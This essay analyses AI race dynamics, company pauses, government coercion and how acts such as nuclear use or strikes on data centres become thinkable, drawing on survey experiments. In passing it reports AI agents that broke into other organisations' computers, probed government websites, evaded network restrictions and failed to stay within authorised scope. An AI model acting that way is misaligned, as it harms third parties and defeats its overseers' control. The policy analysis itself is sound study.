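The more rivals there are in a race, the less any one of them can reduce the risk by dropping out. Suppose ten firms together create a 20 percent chance of disaster, and one firm dropping out lowers it to 19 percent. If that firm would lose 200 in a disaster and 30 by dropping out, it gives up 30 to reduce its expected loss by 2. If all ten stopped together, each would reduce its expected loss by 40 and keep its place in the market. A firm that sincerely feared disaster would therefore keep racing and call for everyone to slow down. A cynical firm that wanted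 to look responsible would do the same, so such calls are weak evidence of what a company believes.

A joint pause is also fragile. If each of the ten firms had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to it, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 percent. Rendall and colleagues call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

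Companies can hurt each other, for instance by withholding their products. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. SpaceX owns xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors. This dispute was about competition rather than safety, and exclusive access to a model is a good way to win customers. But it is a poor way to make a rival slow down, because a company that loses access to one developer's models can usually buy another's.

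Litigation is even slower, and it rarely stops a training run, though it can cost a company money and expose embarrassing emails. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its founding mission. OpenAI released several generations of models while the case went on.

Employees made the threat that has worked fastest. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

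The employees' threat to leave had some features of a good deterrent. They could carry it out even after the board had acted, Microsoft's offer made it credible, and their departure would have left the company worth very little. But they used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove, and the board was meant to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. The board's reasons for the dismissal are still disputed, and safety may not have been the main one. Staff can restrain a company only if most of them want to, and many own shares that lose value if it falls behind.

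When only a few people leave, their employer usually carries on. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Departures can even add to the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and created one of its strongest competitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that valued safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise is appealing because it would turn the end of a race into cooperation. But OpenAI gets to judge which project is close enough and safe enough, and it has kept competing.

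Later commitments made restraint conditional on competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy of not pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

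The new condition makes sense for a single company, since a firm that stops while its rivals continue may only lose the market to them. But if every leading company adopted it, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead, and a close race is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. If one company did pull ahead, only that company would be bound by the promise to pause. This is the unequal race in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the leader slows down and gives the others a reason to hurry.

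A promise to pause if rivals do would be more useful, because in the assurance game it removes the risk of holding back alone. But someone needs to check that the rivals have paused.

Amodei proposed something of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), with three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the whole industry did not need to slow down.

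Altman's reply is a case of one competitor matching another's restraint, but the companies matched each other on the easiest step, which slows none of them much. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared. Inside evaluators could still matter later by telling each company whether the others were keeping to a pause. Any agreement on pace might also conflict with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output.

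### What made companies pause in 2026

Some companies held back in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), and reports by Axios, AFP, Reuters, the Press Trust of India, ETV Bharat, 9to5Mac and 9to5Google.

| What the company did | Apparent reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
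| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Breaches by its own models | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in September | An agent that evaded network restrictions | OpenAI said it would resume once it had better safeguards |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
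| Meta delayed a Muse model | Concerns about safety and security | Zuckerberg cited the delay while playing down the need for a wider slowdown |

Most of these pauses were responses to incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work after their own systems had broken into other people's computers, and both started releasing new models again within weeks. The Associated Press also linked OpenAI's September pause to an incident, in which agents had probed American government websites. An incident makes the danger harder to deny, frightens customers and invites lawsuits. It also makes a pause easier to justify to investors.

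A company's own warnings had less effect. OpenAI limited a release that it had called dangerous, but still went ahead with it. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework, and two days later it began to release the model. It restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

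There is little sign that companies held back because of their rivals. No company is known to have paused because another did, and Google and Anthropic released new models while OpenAI was dealing with its problems. The clearest effect of competition was to weaken Anthropic's pledge in February.

Law restrains companies more reliably when it gives a direct order. When new Chinese rules on humanlike AI services were about to take effect in July, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable the custom agents the rules covered, according to the South China Morning Post. American companies faced nothing as direct. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, does not take effect until January 2027. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Reuters reported that OpenAI asked that month for mandatory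 national rules, which would also bind its competitors. Fear of legal trouble may still have contributed to the pauses, since the Federal Trade Commission had reportedly begun investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Conviction is the hardest motive to identify, because a company that believes AI is dangerous usually has other reasons to be careful. Among the pauses, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely to have come from conviction, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had done any known harm to the public. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and after the summer OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another accident. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence, because the company gave up something valuable when no incident, law or rival required it to.

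### When a government threatens a company

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he might cancel the contract, label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

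This was compellence in Schelling's sense, with a demand, a deadline and a penalty. Amodei refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that its product was essential to national security.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, but the label could force other military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered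 the case.

The government carried out much of its threat but did not get what it demanded. Anthropic also survived the punishment. Reuters, citing a source, reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Anthropic was among the signatories of the White House accord. The right to sue is a company's closest equivalent to a second strike, because it remains available after the government has acted.

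But Anthropic's refusal may have done little to limit how the military could use AI. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it accepted the principle of lawful use that Anthropic had resisted. A government that can turn to another supplier doesn't need the first one to agree, and each supplier knows this when it decides whether to refuse.

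The Pentagon used its power to loosen a company's restrictions. A government that feared losing control of AI could use contracts, labels and emergency powers to tighten them instead, and an American company could challenge that in court as well. A Chinese company that refused its government's demands would be much less likely to win such a case.

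## How actions once thought unthinkable become options

An act is unthinkable to a government when its leaders never consider it, not when they consider it and reject it. President Johnson's advisers considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964 and decided against it, so the attack was thinkable. A more frightening forecast might have changed their minds, but only because they were already considering an attack.

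An unthinkable act can become an option in three ways. The stakes may rise, so that leaders stand to lose more by not acting. Leaders may change their minds about how real the danger is or whether the act would work. Or the norm against the act, meaning the shared sense that it is wrong even when it would be useful, may weaken.

The earlier decision rule, under which a leader acts if *b* × *q* × *D* > *C*, has no place for norms. One way to include them is to treat breaking the norm as a further cost, *M*:

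*b* × *q* × *D* > *C* + *M*.

If *D* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *C* is 20, a leader with no scruples attacks when *b* is above 0.4. An *M* of 20 raises that threshold to 0.8, and if *M* later falls to 5, the threshold drops to 0.5. But a leader who finds the act unthinkable never considers it at all, which is different from giving *M* a high value.

Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) suggests a way to tell whether people consider an act taboo or only dislike it. If the act is really taboo, changing its advantages and drawbacks does little to change their belief that it is wrong. People whose answers shift with those advantages and drawbacks are weighing the act as an option, however much they dislike it.

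### When the stakes rise

If the loss that an act would avert doubles, the strength of belief a leader needs before taking it halves. The table applies this to the four drastic steps from the earlier example, using the same invented costs and chances of success.

| Action | Belief needed if *D* is 100 | If *D* is 200 | If *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a rival's project | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
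| Take over a domestic firm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Halt development alone | No belief is strong enough | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Halt together with the rival | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 |

The effect is clearest for halting alone. When *D* is 100, even a leader who is certain of the danger would not attack, but when *D* is 200, a leader who is 80 percent sure would. In the last column, a leader would attack even when only 5 percent sure. That column might describe someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake, not only the country's position.

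Even when the stakes are high, a joint halt can be better than an attack. With *b* at 0.1 and *D* at 1,000, a joint halt is worth 60 and attacking is worth 30. The table also overstates the value of attacking because it holds *C* fixed, when a rival that thinks the stakes are enormous will fight harder to protect its project. Anyone who reasons this way should also worry that a large enough *D* can justify almost anything.

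### From condemning the bombing of cities to burning them

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians from the air. Britain, France and Germany all agreed, on the condition that their enemies did the same. In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in a single night and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

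In Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the political scientist Daryl Press says that before the United States entered World War II, its government cited the bombing of London and of Chinese cities as proof that the Axis powers were evil. After Pearl Harbor, he says, the country became the greatest practitioner of such bombing "in the blink of an eye". It burned down 64 of Japan's 66 biggest cities before the atomic bombs destroyed the other two.

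Thirty-nine months passed between Pearl Harbor and the firebombing of Tokyo. Britain had also moved in stages. Its bombers began the war dropping leaflets and attacking warships, then turned to German industry in May 1940, after the Germans bombed Rotterdam. In 1941 an official study of photographs found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the government told Bomber Command to target the morale of German civilians. American crews over Japan tried for months to hit individual factories, and switched to incendiary bombs after wind and cloud had spoiled most of their attempts.

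Stakes, beliefs and norms all changed during those years, so the history can't show how much each contributed. Governments thought they were fighting for survival, they learned that precise bombing didn't work, and each raid on their own cities made them less reluctant to bomb enemy cities. But they seldom admitted to giving up the rule against killing civilians. Instead, they broadened the definition of a military target to include whole cities, and Truman called Hiroshima a military base when he announced the first atomic attack.

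Press gives the torture of prisoners as a more recent example. He says proposing it in 2000 would have provoked outrage, but within months of the September 11 attacks, supporting it had become acceptable.

### Bertrand Russell and preventive war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison for his pacifism in the First World War and led the campaign for nuclear disarmament in the late 1950s. In between, while only the United States had the bomb, he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons and threaten war if it refused. In a private 1948 letter, he wrote that such a war would be worth fighting even if Soviet armies first overran Western Europe. After he gave a speech at Westminster School that November, newspapers reported that he had called for an attack on the Soviet Union. He protested that he had only wanted the West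 to be ready for war so that Moscow would give way.

Russell later denied that he had ever favoured preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he conceded that he had and said he did not repent of it. His defenders argue that he wanted to threaten war, not wage it, and expected the threat to work. In the terms used here, that would be compellence. But Russell accepted in the interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out, so the difference is too small to support their defence.

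His values seem to have changed less than his assessment of the risks. He feared a war between two nuclear powers throughout. At first he saw a confrontation as the way to prevent one, but after the first Soviet test in 1949 it seemed likely to start one.

Farley (2011), in *Where is the Nuclear Taboo?*, recalls that some policymakers also once saw preventive nuclear war as a good option, and takes this as a sign that taboos develop over time. NSC-68, the American strategy review of 1950, considered a surprise attack on the Soviet Union and rejected it. In a passage that Schwartz (2024) quotes, it predicted that Americans would probably rally behind such a war, but that many of them, and proportionately more people in Western Europe, would doubt it was just. Preventive nuclear war was therefore among the options considered in 1950. It has since become much harder for a Western official to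 propose, which shows that actions can also stop being options.

### The nuclear taboo and the experiments that tested it

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gave the best-known account of how using nuclear weapons stopped being seen as an option. She argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, first use became so stigmatised that the prohibition works like a taboo. American leaders were acutely aware of public opposition, which in her view was one of the main reasons they did not use the bomb against North Korea, China or North Vietnam. Another scholar, T. V. Paul, instead describes a tradition of non-use, which states maintain partly to protect their reputations.

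Opinion polls suggest that attitudes changed. American approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85 percent that August to 57 percent in 2005 and 46 percent in 2015, according to *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. The desire for revenge fell by an even larger proportion. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 22.7 percent of Americans in November 1945 wished Truman had quickly used many more bombs, compared with 2.9 percent in 2015.

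But it is easy to disapprove of a war that ended 70 years ago. According to Stanford News (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino pointed out that none of these polls had put people in Truman's position of having to weigh American soldiers' lives in the decision. With Press, they began running experiments that came closer to doing so.

In the first experiment, described in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans an invented news story about terrorists in Syria who had nuclear material. The polling firm YouGov supplied representative groups of about 150 people. Each group read a different estimate of how likely a nuclear and a conventional strike were to destroy the target. Pacific Standard reports the results.

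| Chance that a nuclear strike works | Chance that a conventional strike works | Preferred the nuclear strike | Would approve of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 20% | Nearly 48% |
| 90% | 70% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 90% | 45% | 68.6% | 77.2% |

With groups this small, each percentage could be off by about eight points, so the 51 percent in the middle row isn't proof that a majority preferred the nuclear strike. But the rise from about 20 percent to 51 percent is far too large to be chance. Press said the team had expected to need a strong incentive and found that "you barely have to put a finger on the scale". Another group read that the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional one. Even then, 39 percent preferred the nuclear strike.

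By the test given earlier, most of these people were weighing the act. Opponents seemed to be weighing it too, since Press and colleagues found that they mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against America or its allies.

Sagan and Valentino posed a choice closer to Truman's in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In July 2015, they gave a representative sample of Americans a scenario in which Iran attacks a US warship and Congress declares war. The president can march on Tehran, which would likely kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) reports that 55.6 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 47.7 percent still preferred it when it would kill 2 million. Just over 59 percent would have supported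 the president's order to carry it out.

In another version of the survey, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble notes that 41.1 percent took the deal, but 40.3 percent still chose to kill 100,000 people. Some respondents' comments about Iranians and Muslims suggest that hatred and a wish for revenge explain that choice. Saving soldiers can't explain it, because the deal would have saved them too.

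### What later studies found

For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues reran the Iran scenario in autumn 2024 with 2,957 Americans recruited online. They varied the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from no stated figure to 40,000. Across that range, support for the bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8 to 50 percent, and support for the bomb that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent.

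This roughly fits the decision rule, since more people accepted the act when the loss on one side was bigger. But people didn't apply the rule consistently. When 1,000 soldiers or fewer were at risk, it made little difference whether the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. Respondents were also keener to save 8,000 soldiers when that cut losses to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Character also mattered. Slovic and colleagues scored people on eight attitudes that they associate with a wish to punish, such as support for the death penalty. Among the highest scorers, more than 40 percent would have used either bomb to save just 100 soldiers.

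*Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other studies that found ways to reduce support for nuclear strikes. Reminding people of the laws against attacking civilians reduced their support for destroying the Iranian city, as did vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. Experiments in the United States, Japan and South Korea found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation.

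In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested arguments for and against using nuclear weapons by presenting them together, as people would hear them in a real debate. Most had small effects that the opposing argument largely cancelled out, and moral and legal objections had much less effect than people who make them might hope. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that one argument remained persuasive after the other side had replied: that American use of nuclear weapons would encourage others to use them against America or its allies.

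Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also question the method. They object that invented stories leave out the real political stakes and context, and instead used what Donald Trump had said about nuclear weapons in the 2016 campaign. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, think ordinary polls measure considered opinions while survey experiments measure emotional attitudes. If so, neither is the "real" view, though a crisis would probably bring out the emotional one.

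The evidence counts heavily against a taboo in the strict sense among the American public, but it does show a strong aversion that weakens as expected troop deaths rise. When Slovic and colleagues gave no figure for troop losses, about six in seven people chose to continue an unpopular ground war. When the figure was 40,000 deaths, half still refused to use the smaller bomb.

### What public opinion shows about leaders

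Voters don't order nuclear strikes, and the people closer to the decision seem more cautious. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) found American officers and strategists significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) found a similar gap between British members of parliament and British citizens.

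*Atomic responsiveness* tested whether officials listen to the public about using nuclear weapons. It asked 103 British members of parliament and 826 American and British government employees to imagine themselves as national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran kills about 4,700 of their country's troops with missiles and nerve agents. Of the participants compared here, half had read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response, and half that 81 percent would oppose it.

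| Group | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public opposes it | If the public supports it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for the members of parliament narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. In another scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion mattered less, with differences of about 10 points.

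So public opinion can enable a strike as well as restrain one. But the participants were not leaders making a real decision, and most were answering an online survey for a small payment. A leader might also care more about what people will accept after a strike than about what they want before it. In the first row of the Syrian results, more than twice as many people would have approved of the nuclear strike afterwards as would have chosen it.

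That gap matters for sabotage because a government would plan an attack on an AI project in secret. The public would have no say until it was over, and might then rally behind the president. But in the Iran scenario, Iran has already attacked and killed Americans. Preble doubts that people would be as willing to strike first, and a rival that is training a model hasn't killed anyone. A survey about attacking data centres would need to vary how certain the danger was, how many people the strike would kill and whether the target country had nuclear weapons. Considering deaths alone, people should be far more willing to support a strike on a remote data centre than the destruction of a city. The low support for strikes on North Korea suggests that they would be less willing if the target country had nuclear weapons.

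### From a rogue data centre to the escalation ladder

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied in TIME that this was far too little. In his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for a worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wrote, others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent such training.

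Many readers treated this as absurd. When a reporter raised the article at a White House briefing, people in the room laughed. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his measures might start. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky was proposing to attack countries that had never signed the agreement.

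Another commenter, on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged if the risk from AI is about 1 percent, but that everyone would agree to them if it is 50 percent or more. The table at the beginning of this section puts the threshold somewhere between 4 and 40 percent, depending on the size of the loss. On the commenter's view, most people rejected the idea of an airstrike because they thought the danger too unlikely to justify it, not because the idea was taboo.

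Two years later Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put physical attacks on data centres near the top of their escalation ladder, as a last resort. Critics responded with arguments about red lines, intelligence and the risk of war. Schmidt's past as chief executive of Google made the idea harder to ridicule, but the argument had also changed. Yudkowsky's argument depended on the belief that AI would probably kill everyone, while MAIM depends only on the belief that states won't let a rival dominate them, which strategists already held. MAIM also treats sabotage as something governments will do anyway, so readers can discuss it as a prediction, which is easier than endorsing it as a proposal.

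The norm against attacking AI projects had changed less than the debate about it. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that governments still regarded AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". For MAIM to work, governments would have to regard the strikes as legitimate and the training as unacceptable. Researchers at RAND had by then studied preventive attack in some detail and rated it unlikely. Experts now consider an option they once thought unthinkable, though they mostly reject it.

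Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 may also have weakened the norm. A government that wanted to attack a rival's AI project could now cite the strikes as a precedent for targeting data centres, though not for starting a war over them.

### Calls to slow down

Restraint has followed a similar path. Elon Musk signed the open letter of 2023, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not, and Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail. By September 2026, Dario Amodei had written that the industry must pace frontier development, and Altman had agreed. People who could carry out part of the proposal were now making it themselves, after it had come mainly from outside the leading laboratories, though most of their own pauses have been short.

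The heads of two American companies may have changed their beliefs during a summer in which their own systems broke into other organisations' computers. Such incidents also make calling for caution less embarrassing, which lowers *M* for a slowdown. A president who wanted to propose a joint halt could now quote these company heads, whereas in 2023 he or she would have had to quote their critics. That matters because, at every level of stakes in the table, a joint halt needs less belief than an attack.

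### How much risk is acceptable

People who think AI developers are reckless often compare them with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. In 1942 some of those physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly said he would stop the work if the chance of this was more than about three in a million.

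The figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. It comes from a magazine article published in 1959, 14 years after the first test, by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Compton's 1956 memoir describes a stricter rule with no number, that nobody should make the bomb unless calculations reliably showed that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on those calculations, later insisted that such ignition had never been a real possibility.

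Even so, estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Musk has put the chance of a terrible outcome at 10 to 20 percent. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go really badly, a vaguer and broader outcome than extinction. The survey's 5 percent is nearly 17,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. With the world population of 1945, that limit means about 7,000 expected deaths. With today's population, a 5 percent chance of extinction means more than 400 million.

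Comparing Compton's number with the AI figures isn't quite fair. Physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, but the AI figures are guesses about machines that don't exist yet, and some researchers think the true risk is close to zero. Compton's number was also the most risk he would accept, whereas the AI figures are estimates of the risk from people who have seldom said at what level they would stop.

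A better defence for developers is that somebody else would build the technology if they didn't. If the risk would be 4.5 percent without a particular company and 5 percent with it, the company adds only half a percentage point, but that is still about 1,700 times Compton's figure. Compton could have made the same excuse, since he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But according to his memoir, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending humanity.

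Compton seems to have found it unthinkable to impose a serious risk of extinction on everyone. Company heads now discuss such a risk in interviews while they continue the work that creates it. No government voted to accept the risk. Imposing it became an option because developers presented it as a forecast rather than asking anyone to approve it.

Foreign leaders can read these interviews. A leader who took the researchers' 5 percent figure literally and valued the loss at 1,000 would be just past the point in the table where an attack seems worthwhile. Most leaders probably don't take such figures literally, but a company that says its product might end civilisation gives its country's rivals a justification for sabotage.

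### Whether norms adapt, and whether talk helps them

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but reply that "geopolitical norms adapt to strategic realities". They ask how absurd mutually assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. They argue that as security officials come to understand superintelligence, governments will find it easier to justify sabotage at home and abroad.

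Norms can also shift toward restraint, as they did with nuclear weapons. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, nuclear attack became harder to propose than it had been in Russell's day. If the United States and China both come to depend on data centres that neither can fully protect, they might conclude that neither should attack the other's, as India and Pakistan did with their nuclear installations. Which norm emerges will depend on whether leaders think a rival's AI will only make the rival stronger or will leave their own country helpless.

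Some also worry that strategists who write about sabotage help to bring it about. The best evidence on whether talk alone weakens a norm comes from Russia, where politicians and commentators have called for nuclear strikes since the invasion of Ukraine. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports a survey experiment that found no significant change in Russians' approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO. Russians may not answer such questions freely in wartime, and their views may differ from the Kremlin's. Still, years of such calls seem to have had little effect on ordinary Russians.

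Putting an act on a list of options may make it seem more acceptable than talking about it does. When Slovic and colleagues offered both bombs alongside the ground war, one of the strongest predictors of choosing the smaller bomb was a feeling that killing 100,000 people was somehow better than killing 2 million. They compare this to a car dealer's inflated sticker price, which makes the real price look like a bargain. An escalation ladder could have the same effect by accident. A president who sees "missile strike" at the top of the page may find "cut the power to the data centre" moderate, although it could black out a city and start a war.

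Refusing to discuss unthinkable actions is also dangerous. Herman Kahn defended writing about nuclear war in his 1962 book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, arguing that refusing to think about it would not prevent it. Press observes that acts leaders find inconceivable in peacetime become conceivable, and even attractive, in a crisis. When Kennedy's advisers first met in October 1962 to discuss the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, they leaned towards bombing them. During several days of private argument, Robert Kennedy objected that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor, with America as the attacker. The president chose a blockade. If he had been forced to decide on the first day, that objection might have come too late.

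Discussing sabotage therefore seems less dangerous than preparing it, provided the discussion includes the reasons against sabotage. The experiments suggest that, of these reasons, the fear of setting a precedent would remain persuasive longest in an argument. The United States has more large AI data centres than any other country, so it would have the most to lose if attacking them became normal.
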